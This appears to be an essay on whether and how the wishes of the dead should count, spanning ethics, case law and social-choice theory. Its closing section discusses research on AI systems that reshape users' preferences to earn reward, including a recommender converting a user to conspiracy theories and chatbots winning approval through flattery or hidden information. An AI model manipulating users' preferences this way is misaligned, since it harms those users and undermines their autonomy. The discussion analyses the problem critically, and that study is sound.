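Landsburg thinks we should reassure people about what will happen after their deaths, but need not always do what we said we would. In his example, you must kill two of the four people in two happily married, childless couples. Plan A is to kill one person from each couple, and plan B is to kill both members of one couple. All four ask for plan A, so that whoever dies will leave a loving spouse to remember them.

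Landsburg would ignore the preferences of the dead, and prefers an outcome in which two people are still happily married to one in which two people are grieving. He would promise plan A and carry out plan B if the situation happened only once, but might choose plan A if it were going to recur, to keep his assurances credible.

A commenter called Harold assigned a value of 3 to surviving and 2 to dying but leaving a surviving spouse. If both spouses survive, each gets an extra 1.

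| People counted | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | 8 |
| The two survivors | 6 | 8 |

An agent with the time-relative rule chooses plan A if it chooses only once, because all four people are alive at that point. But two other readers, Sam Wilson and John Faben, suggested that the agent could kill one person first and then ask the others again. Suppose surviving together adds 1.5 instead of 1. At the start, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 9. After the first death, plan A would give the widowed spouse 3 and the other two an average of 2.5 each, for a total of 8. Plan B would give the widowed spouse nothing and the other two 4.5 each, for a total of 9, so the agent switches to plan B.

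So people who want plan A need a commitment that the agent can't undo after the first death. Ana is in the same position. At time 0, she and Ben together have reason to want a reliable assurance that the agent will keep her grave, but at time 1 the agent would gain 11 points by breaking that assurance. If the agent is honest with Ana, it must admit that it will have a reason to break the assurance as soon as she is dead.

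Landsburg defends the lie by saying that we normally defer to people's preferences to make them happy, and that we know deferring won't make them happy here. A preference utilitarian who uses the logician's sense of satisfaction can't rely on this defence. The four people wanted a loving spouse to remember them, and falsely believing that one would doesn't satisfy that wish.

The agent could instead bind itself by freezing its list of people at time 0, which Wei Dai argued it has reason to do. This would save Ana's grave, but it protects only people alive on that date. Suppose Ana's mother died a year earlier and lies in the next grave. The agent counts Ana's wish but not her mother's, so it may keep Ana's grave and clear her mother's, unless Ana or Ben objects. Cleo is born later and never joins the list, so her burial wish never counts in its own right, even though she lives to ninety.

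The agent could instead leave its list open and bind itself to one wish at a time, with a covenant for Ana's grave now and another for Cleo's when she grows up. This would be more like a system of wills, but the agent must be unable to cancel a covenant after the person it was made for dies. No covenant made now can restore the weight of a wish whose holder is already dead.

### Giving the dead weight of their own

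The most direct solution is to keep counting Ana's utility, as the timeless rule does. Her 10 then still counts even if the breach is secret, everyone who knew her is gone and her society is nearing its end. Luper argues that some events after people's deaths are good or bad for them, and that the dead therefore have moral standing. Heathwood, however, has the impression that most people, if asked, deny that such events can benefit or harm us. A footnote to *What We Owe the Past* records a similar objection from a reader named Justis, that only living beings can accrue utility, which Chen finds "somewhat compelling". This objection matters less if utility ranks whole histories, as Ana's does.

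*Respect, agency, and posthumous wishes* tries to avoid the question of the dead person's standing by starting from agency, the capacity to observe, reason and act. Anyone who disagrees expects others to take their choice to disagree seriously, so they already value at least their own agency. A wish about what happens after death is also a choice, often one that shaped a person's life, as when someone keeps an heirloom for years in order to leave it to a child. Dismissing it just because that person has died is inconsistent with valuing choices. This holds even if nobody finds out that the wish was ignored, just as a lie can be wrong even if nobody discovers it.

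The same argument limits what the dead can ask of us. Your neighbour has a duty to water your plants only if they agreed to it, not just because you pushed your house key through their letterbox with a note. Even if they agreed, nobody could expect them to run into a burning house to save the plants. Likewise, people can't impose special tasks on their heirs without consent, and a change of circumstances may release an heir who did consent.

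This explains the secret breach well, but it is a large step from valuing agency to honouring the choices of the dead. Someone could consistently value agency only for what it does for the people who have it, and see no reason to honour a choice when nobody is left to benefit. It is also unclear how to add respect for a choice to Ben's 6 and Cleo's 9. People can carefully draft a will that expresses mild preferences, or have a sudden, intense wish with very little thought behind it.

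Dorsey looks for the reason to follow a dead person's wishes in our relationship with that person. If a friend wants to deliver a present to her mother, you have reason to help, and that reason need not be that helping would make your friend's life go better. Friends have reason to adopt each other's goals. Dorsey thinks something similar can be true after a death. If your grandfather wanted his ashes scattered in Baffin Bay, you may do something wrong by not scattering them there, whether or not it affects his welfare. Dorsey leaves open whether the wrong would be a moral one.

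Friendship also naturally explains what is wrong with a secret breach, since you can betray a friend without anyone knowing. The last person alive could still have a reason to tend a friend's grave. For the harder case of a person with no survivors, Dorsey appeals to civic association, the relationship between people and the political institutions they live under. This could give a state some reason to respect the will of a woman nobody remembers. The tie seems weaker than the one between a grandson and his grandfather, but it may be reason enough to honour a will.

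Dorsey's view does not make the time-relative rule more favourable to Ana, because the agent counts what Ben actually wants, not what friendship gives him reason to want.

### The dead outnumber the living

About a hundred billion people have ever lived and around eight billion are alive now, so the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. If every wish counts in proportion to its strength, the dead could outweigh the living on any question where enough of the dead agreed. Rønnow-Rasmussen's empty world was an extreme example of this.

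Joel McGuire's *What we owe the past*, a separate piece from Chen's post of the same title, gives a more practical one. Suppose that satisfying people's actual desires matters even after they die, that more people have lived in the past than will live in the future, and that the dead had coherent desires we can still satisfy. Then we should try to improve past lives rather than future ones. McGuire suggests that one such desire, shared by all your ancestors, was for you to pass on their genes, which may be a reason to reconsider a vasectomy. McGuire can't stand this kind of desire theory. It is also doubtful that people who had children wanted an unbroken line of descendants for ever, though plenty of the dead did have strong views about how their descendants should live.

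The dead often disagreed with each other, which helps a little. Landsburg notes that many people died hoping their own estates would stay intact, but perhaps just as many died hoping we would tax other people's.

We could count only wishes that left some record. As Smolensky says, the law can't protect an interest that nobody can know about after the person's death. This rule would exclude nearly all of the hundred billion dead, but for a practical reason that will matter less as people leave fuller records. Another option is to count only what the dead wanted for their own bodies, property and work. That would protect Ana's grave and exclude the ancestors' hopes for grandchildren, but it would also exclude a dead father's wish for his daughters' happiness.

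Another option is to let the weight of a wish fade after death. Suppose that it halves every twenty years, that sixty million people die each year, and that each leaves one wish of equal strength. A wish then keeps 96.6% of its weight from one year to the next, so the total can never exceed 60 million ÷ (1 − 0.966), or about 1.8 billion full-strength wishes. If each of the eight billion living people also has one wish of that strength, the dead can't outweigh the living when the living agree. However, like any discount that starts at death, a fading weight makes the verdict depend on the date.

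### What courts enforce

Courts have to settle these conflicts without a theory of utility, and they enforce only some of the wishes of the dead. Smolensky finds four considerations that limit the legal rights of the dead in the United States.

One factor is whether death makes the right impossible to exercise. The dead can't marry or vote, and an artist who dies can't finish a painting, though if the patron dies the estate must still pay for it. Another is how important the right is. Margaret McIntyre died while fighting a $100 fine for distributing anonymous leaflets, and the Supreme Court let her executor continue the case, which he won in 1995. A third is time. Some states protect the commercial use of a dead person's identity for a set period, which ranges from ten years to a hundred. Courts also consider conflicts with the living. A Pennsylvania court allowed a gift to unmarried sons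 on condition that they married women of Greek descent and Orthodox religion, but it struck down a similar condition that would have encouraged a divorce.

Smolensky explains why death weakens a right without always ending it. If someone spreads a false rumour about a businessman just before he dies, he is embarrassed and angry, and the rumour also damages his reputation, his family and his estate. If the rumour starts just after his death, he can't feel embarrassed or angry, but much of the other damage remains. His interest in his reputation therefore loses only some of its importance when he dies, whereas Ana's 10 loses all of its importance under the time-relative rule.

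It is hard to tell from such decisions whether judges give weight to the dead themselves or only to the living, because a judge can decide a case without settling that question. On the Will Theory of rights, only beings who can make choices have rights, so laws that seem to protect the dead really serve the living. Smolensky prefers the Interest Theory, on which anyone whose interests the law protects can have rights, and points out that the court treated McIntyre's claim as hers, not the public's. But living speakers also benefit from knowing that their claims can outlast them.

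Smolensky reports that American courts uphold most burial requests, even against the wishes of the living. English courts have been less willing to do so. In *Williams v Williams* (1882), a man had asked a friend, Miss Williams, to burn his body, but his executors buried him. She had him dug up after misleading the Home Secretary about her plans, had him cremated abroad, and sued the executors for the cost. She lost because English law does not treat a corpse as property, so he could not dispose of his body by will. An executor may still follow the dead person's wishes, as one did in *Grandison v Nembhard* (1989). In *Burrows v HM Coroner for Preston* (2008), the court held that human rights law required it to take a dead boy's views on his funeral into account, though this did not make them binding.

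Australian and Canadian courts have mostly followed the English approach. In *Smith v Tamworth City Council* (1997), a New South Wales court held that an executor who is willing to arrange the burial has the right to do so, and should consult others but need not obey them. In the Ontario case of *Hunter v Hunter* (1930), a man who had become a Catholic shortly before his death wanted a Catholic burial. His son and executor refused, and the court upheld the son's right to decide. British Columbia has since passed a statute that lets people bind whoever arranges their funeral by leaving written instructions in a will or a prepaid funeral contract, unless following them would be unreasonable, impracticable or cause hardship.

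So in England Ana could leave her savings to a stranger, subject to some protection for her family and dependants, but she couldn't be sure of choosing her own grave, even if she cared far more about the grave. Her best hope might be to leave her executor money on condition that he carries out her burial instructions. This difference comes more from the history of property law than from the strength of people's preferences.

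Other limits protect people who come later. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1824 that the Creator "has made the earth for the living, not the dead". In *Eyerman v Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975), a Missouri court refused to carry out a woman's instruction to demolish her house after her death, because this would have harmed the neighbours and the heirs and the court saw no benefit in it. The court also observed that living owners are naturally restrained from destroying their property by their wish to enjoy it, whereas only a court restrains the dead. This is a good reason to treat a wish differently after death, whether or not the dead can benefit.

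The traditional rule against perpetuities invalidates many private gifts of property if it might remain uncertain who will get them for more than 21 years after the death of everyone relevant who was alive when the gift took effect. Someone can therefore provide for children and perhaps grandchildren, but can't control the family's land for ever. Charitable trusts can last much longer, though courts may change their purposes when the original ones become impossible. The time-relative rule wouldn't produce this arrangement, because it gives a dead person's will no weight of its own, and neither would the timeless rule, because it never lets that weight expire.

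## Whether a social ranking can leave out the past

A town council choosing between two sites for a reservoir doesn't ask how happy the town's medieval inhabitants were, and it would be strange if their happiness affected which site was better. Welfare economists have studied when a ranking of outcomes can ignore the past. They mostly use "utility" to mean how well someone's life goes, but their results are about how to combine the numbers, so the results also apply to sums of preference satisfaction.

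### Independence of the utilities of the dead

Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, compare histories that can differ in how many people live, when they are born, how long they live and how well off they are. One of their axioms, or conditions on an acceptable ranking, is "independence of the utilities of the dead". Suppose that Otto, a miller who died in 1700, has a utility of 30 whichever site the council chooses. The axiom requires the council to rank the sites the same way if Otto's utility is instead 3 under both options.

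The other conditions are fairly standard:

- Strong Pareto: if nobody has a lower lifetime utility in one history than in another, and somebody has a higher one, the first history is better. If everyone has the same lifetime utility in both, they are equally good, whatever the dates of birth.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which person has which utility.
- Continuity: very small changes in utility don't cause jumps in the ranking.
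- Existence of critical levels: there is some utility at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes things neither better nor worse.

Together, these conditions let us ignore the utility of many more people than Otto. Suppose a choice affects Ben and Cleo but leaves their neighbour Emil with a utility of 7 either way. Because birth dates don't matter, each option is as good as one in which Emil lived and died centuries ago with the same utility. In that version the axiom lets us ignore how high his utility was, so we can ignore it in the original version too. The same goes for anyone the choice doesn't affect, whether dead, alive or not yet born.

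A ranking with this property has to be a kind of sum. Blackorby and colleagues show that it must have the form

V(w) = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)], summed over every person i who exists at some time in w.

Here g is an increasing function, which can give extra weight to people who are badly off, and α is the critical level. The timeless rule is the simplest case, where g leaves utilities unchanged and α is zero.

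The conditions also rule out giving people less weight because they are born later. Suppose one person has a utility of 10 and another has 2, and they are born a century apart. Swapping their birth dates leaves both utilities unchanged, so it can't make the history better or worse. But a rule that discounted later lives would rank the history higher if the person with 10 were born first.

### The Egyptology objection

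Ranking histories by the average utility of everyone who ever lives violates the axiom. Suppose ten people lived in ancient Egypt, ten people alive now have a utility of 5 each, and a couple could have a child with a utility of 6 without affecting anyone else.

| Utility of each Egyptian | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 7.43 |

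The child, who would have 6, raises the average if the Egyptians had 4 each and lowers it if they had 10 each. Evidence that the Egyptians lived better than we thought would therefore be a reason against having the child. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, traces this Egyptology objection to Parfit. On a simple sum, the child adds 6 in either case. The objection applies only when the options differ in how many people live, because otherwise the average and the sum give the same ranking.

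Grill would average utility separately for the people born in each year, then add the averages together. The ancient Egyptian averages are the same with or without the child, so they no longer affect the decision. But the total now depends on when people are born. Two people with utilities of 10 and 2 contribute their average, 6, if they are born in the same year, but 12 if they are born in different years, although neither is any better off. This violates the Pareto condition above. Grill considers it a merit that the view values a population's survival over time, but it is odd that spacing out the same births should make the world so much better.

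The value of adding a life still depends on how well off the other people born that year are. Grill finds this hard to accept for people who already exist, but less so for future people, because we may care that future generations live well without caring how large they are.

A social ranking can also keep the axiom and let birth dates matter. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Birth-date dependent population ethics*, do this by weakening the Pareto condition, which leads to rules with a recursive structure.

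### Choosing a critical level

A positive critical level is one way to avoid Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 5 and g leaves utilities unchanged.

| Population | Total with critical level 0 | Total with critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 people at 1 | 10,000 | −40,000 |
| 10,000 people at 6 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

The people at 1 no longer outweigh the people at 50, but the people at 6 do. In *Population axiology*, Greaves calls this the weak repugnant conclusion and points out that it is easier to accept if we set the critical level high enough that a life just above it is fairly good.

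This makes another problem worse. With a critical level of 5, adding a hundred people at 2 lowers the total by 300, while adding ten people at −10 lowers it by only 150. By this rule, it is better to add ten people whose lives are worse than nothing than a hundred whose lives are worth living. With a higher critical level, adding people with even better lives would lower the total.

Anyone who uses the timeless rule has to make a similar choice, because moving the zero of everyone's scale has the same effect on the ranking as changing the critical level.

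### Why the axiom doesn't exclude Ana

Suppose Otto is one of Ana's ancestors, who was buried at sea and never cared about the plot.

| Person | Graveyard (K) | Playground (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Otto | 30 | 30 |
| Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 44 | 45 |

At time 1, Otto and Ana are both dead. If we leave Otto out, the totals are 14 for K and 15 for P, so the playground still wins by 1. If we leave Ana out as well, it wins by 11. The axiom allows us to leave out Otto, because his utility is the same under both options, but not Ana, because her utility is 10 under K and 0 under P.

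A council that follows the timeless rule can therefore ignore nearly everyone who has died, without denying that their lives mattered. It needs to know only about the dead whose utilities its decision would change. This is much less work than adding up a hundred billion lives, though it could still be a lot if many of the dead had wishes about the matter.

If utility measures how well a life went and nothing after death can affect that, then every dead person is like Otto, and the axiom lets us leave them all out. But the assumption about utility, not the axiom, excludes Ana's wish. Someone can accept the same axiom and still count Ana if they think, like Pitcher, that a neglected grave can make her life worse.

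A rule that ignored the dead even when their utilities differed would also conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose Ben and Cleo don't care what happens to the plot. Then keeping the grave is better by Ana's preferences and no worse by anyone else's, so a ranking that respects the preferences of everyone who ever lives must put it first. But the time-relative rule gives a tie at time 1.

### The past of people who are still alive

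We can ignore Otto's happiness because his life is over, but it is harder to ignore the earlier years of people who are still alive. Suppose the critical level is 5 and we can add a year worth 3. The total rises by 3 if the year extends an existing person's life, but falls by 2 if it is the whole life of a new person. We therefore need to know whether the person was already alive before that year.

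Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) show in *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics* that this problem is general. Given some basic assumptions, an evaluation based only on present and future utilities can agree with a single timeless ranking only if that ranking leads to the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of zero, for example, the extra year adds 3 in both cases, so we don't need to know about the past. An earlier version of *Intertemporal Population Ethics* similarly concludes that a principle must take some account of history to be ethically acceptable.

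Zuber (2011), in *The Aggregation of Preferences*, asks when a ranking can ignore the past altogether. He considers people who each have their own course of consumption over time, and requires three things of the social ranking:

- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It is history-independent, so what has already happened doesn't affect how it ranks the possible futures.
- It is time-consistent, so a plan judged best now is still judged best later if nothing unexpected has happened.

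Zuber proves that a social ranking can leave out the past only if each person's utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period, and the ranking is a weighted sum of those utilities. He thinks real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions. If Lena enjoys a concert less when she went to one the night before, her utility isn't a sum of separate amounts, and an agent choosing her entertainment for tonight needs to know what she did yesterday.

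Requiring a weighted sum also rules out giving priority to people whose lives have gone badly so far. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima 2023) shows the problem with trying to help the worst off while ignoring the past. Al and Bill have the same preferences, valuing each period's consumption in proportion to its amount and giving each period half the weight of the one before.

| First period | Every later period | Value at the start |
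|---|---|---|
| Al 20, Bill 0 | Al 0, Bill 10 | Al 20, Bill 10 |
| Al 20, Bill 0 | Al 2, Bill 8 | Al 22, Bill 8 |
| Al 8, Bill 8 | Al 12, Bill 2 | Al 20, Bill 10 |
| Al 8, Bill 8 | Al 14, Bill 0 | Al 22, Bill 8 |

In the first two rows, Al has spent heavily and has nothing left. If we look only at later periods, we should transfer 2 from Bill to Al, which takes us from the first row to the second. By time consistency, the second row must also be better than the first when judged from the start. Both men value the third row exactly as much as the first, and the fourth exactly as much as the second. So if we respect their preferences, the fourth row must be better than the third. But if we look only at later periods, we should prefer the third row, since Bill has nothing in the fourth.

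Miyagishima drops the requirement to help the worst off regardless of the past, partly because Al may be responsible for his own poverty. He proposes comparing people by the value of their whole lives from the initial period. This rule is time-consistent and egalitarian, but applying it requires a record of who consumed what in the past.

The timeless rule can meet Zuber's conditions and still count Ana's preferences, as long as everyone's utilities add up across periods. History independence lets the agent ignore what people received in the past, but what they wanted for the future still matters because their preferences are among those the agent has to combine.

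### Groups with different discount rates

A ranking can also be inconsistent even when nobody dies, is born or changes their mind. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, final version 2015) gives the example of a couple called Constantine and Patience. Each day's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. These numbers are their discount factors. They choose by adding their utilities, and can have either a benefit worth 10 to each of them on one day or one worth 15 to each on the next.

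| Choice, as judged today | Value of 10 on the earlier day | Value of 15 on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

Together, Constantine and Patience take 10 if it is available today, but plan to wait for 15 if the choice is a day away. Tomorrow they will face the choice in the first row and change their plan. Constantine always wants the earlier benefit and Patience always wants the later one, but moving the choice a day further away weakens Constantine's preference more. His falls from 2.5 to 1.25, while Patience's falls from 2 to 1.6.

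Jackson and Yariv consider people who share a stream of consumption over several periods and each discount it at their own constant rate. They prove that if the members of a group have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time-consistent must follow one member's preferences alone, though which member it follows can differ between groups.

A natural compromise would be to use the average discount factor. Suppose one person cares only about the first day, so her discount factor is 0, while another values every day equally, so his is 1. They compare three plans, each covering three days, and we can also value each plan with the average factor, ½.

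| Amount on each day | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor ½ | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both people prefer the second plan to the first, but the compromise, which uses the average discount factor of ½, ranks the first plan higher.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third person with a discount factor of ½ joins them. A majority prefers the second plan to the first, a majority prefers the third to the second, and a majority prefers the first to the third, so whichever plan they choose, two of the three people would rather have another.

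### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's result depends on a stricter definition of time consistency than the usual one. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: if the couple prefer one plan to another today, and both plans begin in the same way, they will still prefer the rest of it tomorrow.
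- Time invariance: the couple rank possible futures in the same way whatever the date, counting each future from the day they evaluate it.
- Stationarity: on any one day, putting off two plans by a day, with the same thing happening first in both, doesn't change which one the couple prefer.

Yoram Halevy observed in 2015 that any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. For example, suppose the couple are time-consistent and time-invariant. By time consistency, they prefer "dinner, then plan A" to "dinner, then plan B" today exactly when they prefer A to B tomorrow. By time invariance, they prefer A to B tomorrow exactly when they would prefer A to B if the plans started today. Adding dinner before both plans therefore doesn't change their preference, so their preferences are stationary.

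Constantine and Patience's combined preferences aren't stationary, so they can't be both time-invariant and consistent. If the two give each other equal weight every morning, their combined preferences are time-invariant but inconsistent. To be consistent, they must keep judging by the values they assigned on the first day. This is equivalent to multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor every day, so Constantine has about 38% of the weight after one day, with Patience having 62%, and less than 1% after ten days.

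The difference affects how to interpret an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which subjects chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal point out that the subjects made only single choices between fixed plans. The experiment therefore showed a lack of stationarity, but couldn't show whether anyone would have changed a plan later.

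Whether a group should be time-consistent or time-invariant may depend on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns ten years later sees two people with the same claims as before, so she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha.

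In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) give an example in which consistency looks harsh. A planner divides resources between a patient person and one who cares only about today. The plan that best respects their first-day preferences leaves the second person with nothing from the next day onwards. They doubt that a planner could carry out this plan. They also object that giving up time invariance makes consistency trivial, since a society could adopt any ranking on the first day and commit to it for ever.

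Hayashi and Lombardi's solution keeps time consistency and time invariance but weakens the requirement to respect unanimity. Society must follow a shared preference only if everyone would still have it when using any other member's discount factor. The social discount factor must still come from one member, possibly the median member, but society can average what people want within each period. Hayashi and Lombardi also mention a proposal by Feng and Ke that requires society to follow a preference only if every individual in every generation shares it, which lets people not yet born veto what the living agree on.

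### What each rule gives up

The time-relative rule is not time-consistent. It applies in the same way at every date, and if each generation had the same mix of preferences about its own present and future, it would also be time-invariant. Suppose every generation in a town consists of one person like Constantine and one like Patience, and that they discount benefits to later generations as the couple discounted later days. Each generation takes 10 for itself instead of leaving 15 for the next, while hoping that the next will be less greedy. In the graveyard example, the mix of preferences changes, so the rule ranks the two uses differently at the two dates.

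The fixed-date rule gives up time invariance because it treats T₀ as special. In the town, it would let the first generation take its 10 and then make the second generation wait, because that is what the first generation wanted. The second generation has the same preferences about its own situation as the first had, but the rule treats it differently because it came later.

Millner and Heal think time invariance may better describe what happens when successive generations govern themselves, because past and future people have no voice in the decision. They illustrate this with a country that discovers a large oil deposit and must decide in each generation how much to extract. But they say this doesn't show that the living ought to decide alone. For a moral ranking, they suggest adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone born at any time, which is time-consistent.

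The timeless rule is time-consistent for the same reason, but it isn't time-invariant if it counts the wishes of the dead. Suppose two people like Ana had died, each with a preference of strength 10 for keeping a grave on the plot. With Ben and Cleo alive and the same two uses available, the graveyard would win by 24 to 15. The living would have the same preferences as before, but the agent would choose differently because of who had lived there earlier.

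## AI systems that serve people whose preferences they can change

Millner and Heal's planner can give some of Bertha's savings to Ada but can't make Bertha less patient. An AI assistant that talks to someone every day may affect what that person wants, and its developers must decide which of the person's preferences to train it to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should obey her earlier or her later instructions. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging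 her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly and truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

The old objection about changing people instead of the world also applies to a fairly ordinary product, an AI system that can change the preferences of the people it serves. Carroll and colleagues stated the objection mathematically, and later researchers have adopted their formulation.

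### A model in which preferences change

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. In the usual model, the world is in some state *s* at each step, the agent takes an action *a*, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the "cognitive state" of the person the agent serves, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both *s* and θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same person may score the same event differently before and after θ changes.

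A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and values of θ over a number of steps H, called the horizon. To say which policy is best, we need a single score for each trajectory, but different values of θ give different scores. Let rₜ(θ) be the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to what happens at step t. Three obvious ways to score a trajectory, each summed over all H steps, are:

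- By initial preferences: Σ rₜ(θ₀)
- By real-time preferences: Σ rₜ(θₜ)
- By final preferences: Σ rₜ(θ_H)

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. By his natural preferences, each step of showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 and each step of doing nothing is worth 10. By his altered preferences, showing them is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100. Bob starts in his natural state, and the table gives the scores over five steps.

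| Scored by | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | −500 | 50 |
| Real-time preferences | 300 | 50 |
| Final preferences | 500 | 50 |

Under real-time preferences, the first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his natural preferences when it happens, but each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influence scores a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps (20 against 0), but influence is better over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows with each further step. Under final preferences, influence is better even over one step, because the Bob who evaluates that step is already a conspiracy theorist.

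Scoring by initial preferences is the fixed-date rule applied to one person. Scoring by real-time preferences resembles Bykvist's diagonal, since it judges each period by the attitudes the person has during it. The timeless rule needs a single uᵢ(w), which could come from either real-time or final preferences, and in both cases the rule would recommend converting Bob. An agent following the time-relative rule would leave Bob alone while he had his natural preferences. But if a friend converted him, the agent would start showing him conspiracy theories, even though doing nothing for a single step would restore his natural preferences.

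Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these scores without meaning to. A recommender system that learns from clicks is rewarded according to each user's preferences at the moment of clicking, which is close to real-time scoring. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This is more like scoring by final preferences, and could teach a model to win approval by flattery or by hiding information. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, but they suggest that the problem affects systems already in use.

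### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that an AI system that plans further ahead has more reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a fairly broad class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible sets of preferences, every action has a predictable effect, and the person moves from the first set to the second only if the agent takes a particular action. The change is permanent. Suppose that, judged by real-time preferences, the agent can get a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person.

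This is because the agent bears the cost of the change once but collects the benefit at every later step, as it does with Bob. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the reasoning is the same.)

The condition depends on comparing the strength of a person's earlier and later preferences. If the altered Bob valued each step of conspiracy theories at only 5, an AI system would never gain by converting him. But a system that can change people in many different ways needs to find only one change that makes them easier to please.

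A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose clickbait pleases a user now but makes them lose faith in the recommendations and enjoy all later ones less. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead will account for the later loss of enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

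### Entrenchment and the reluctant poet

Scoring by initial preferences gives the right answer if Bob starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns its goal from Charlie, a user who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them.

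Developers could periodically retrain the system on the person's latest preferences, which would be close to the time-relative rule. But by then the system will have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, so he will ask for more of the same.

A system that scores everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant motivates him, he will become a poet, find that he hates it, and give each step of his new life a score of −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there for as long as it can.

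The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. But it will keep making him miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. An agent following the time-relative rule would also push him into poetry, but would stop once he hated it.

### Five other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. These are the other five:

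| Objective | How it judges a policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each step if the AI had done nothing | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By real-time preferences, allowing only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | By the immediate reward of each action | Chooses clickbait |
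| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By whether every set of preferences the person could come to have favours it over doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

All of these objectives leave Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, except the privileged objective, which depends on the designer's choice. But another case has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want to be nudged.

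Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other system to convert Bob. No formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can give both answers, because the two cases are identical in the model. We could distinguish them by adding more information, such as how the change comes about. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their scrutiny by deceiving them. That helps to explain what is wrong with converting Bob by deceiving him. It is less helpful with Diana, because the exercise changes her rather than an argument doing so.

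We could also consider what people think about having their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model captures these views only indirectly, through the rewards for particular actions, because no reward function directly evaluates a change from one set of preferences to another.

### Requiring every preference to agree

ParetoUD is meant to allow good influence without specifying which preferences are right. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences θ the person could reach. From the qualifying policies, the agent must choose one that can't be improved under one θ without being made worse under another.

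Over five steps, doing nothing is worth 50 by Bob's natural preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories even once would reduce this to −60, so his natural preferences rule out any influence. Doing nothing is worth −500 by his altered preferences, but it still passes, because the test is only whether an option scores worse than doing nothing. The trainer must leave Diana on the sofa for the same reason.

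The test would allow something that both sets of preferences favour. Doing nothing is worth 10 by Bob's natural preferences and −100 by those he would have as a conspiracy theorist, so if the system could recommend a film worth 20 and 0 respectively, it should. But each additional set of preferences he could come to have might rule out more policies. If an AI system could give him either some preference or its exact opposite, any policy that passes must score exactly the same as doing nothing by both. This is much like the cancellation RobinZ found in Hanson's proposal to count every possible creature.

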